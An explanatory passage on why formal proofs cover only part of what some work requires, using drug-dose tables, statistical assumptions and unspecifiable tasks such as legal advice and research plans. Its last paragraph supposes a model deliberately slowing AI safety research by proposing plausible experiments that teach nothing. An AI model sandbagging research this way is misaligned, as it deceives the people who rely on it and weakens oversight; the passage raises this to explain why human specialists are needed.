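For some work, people know how to specify only part of what is required. A program that calculates drug doses could come with a proof that it never exceeds the limits in a table. But a pharmacist has to supply the table, and the proof is useful only if those limits are sensible.

Other work depends on facts about the world that no formal proof can establish. In the toothpaste study, a computer could confirm every calculation but not the assumption that the scores are independent. A developer could require every analysis to state its assumptions, but a specialist would have to judge whether they were true.

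No usable specification exists for good legal advice, a fair summary of a dispute or a promising research plan. A developer that insisted on proof would have to reject all such work, so it needs human specialists or critics instead. Much of the AI safety research that companies now give to agents also lacks a usable specification. A model could deliberately slow that research down by proposing a plausible experiment that teaches nobody anything, and a proof that the code runs as described wouldn't reveal the problem.
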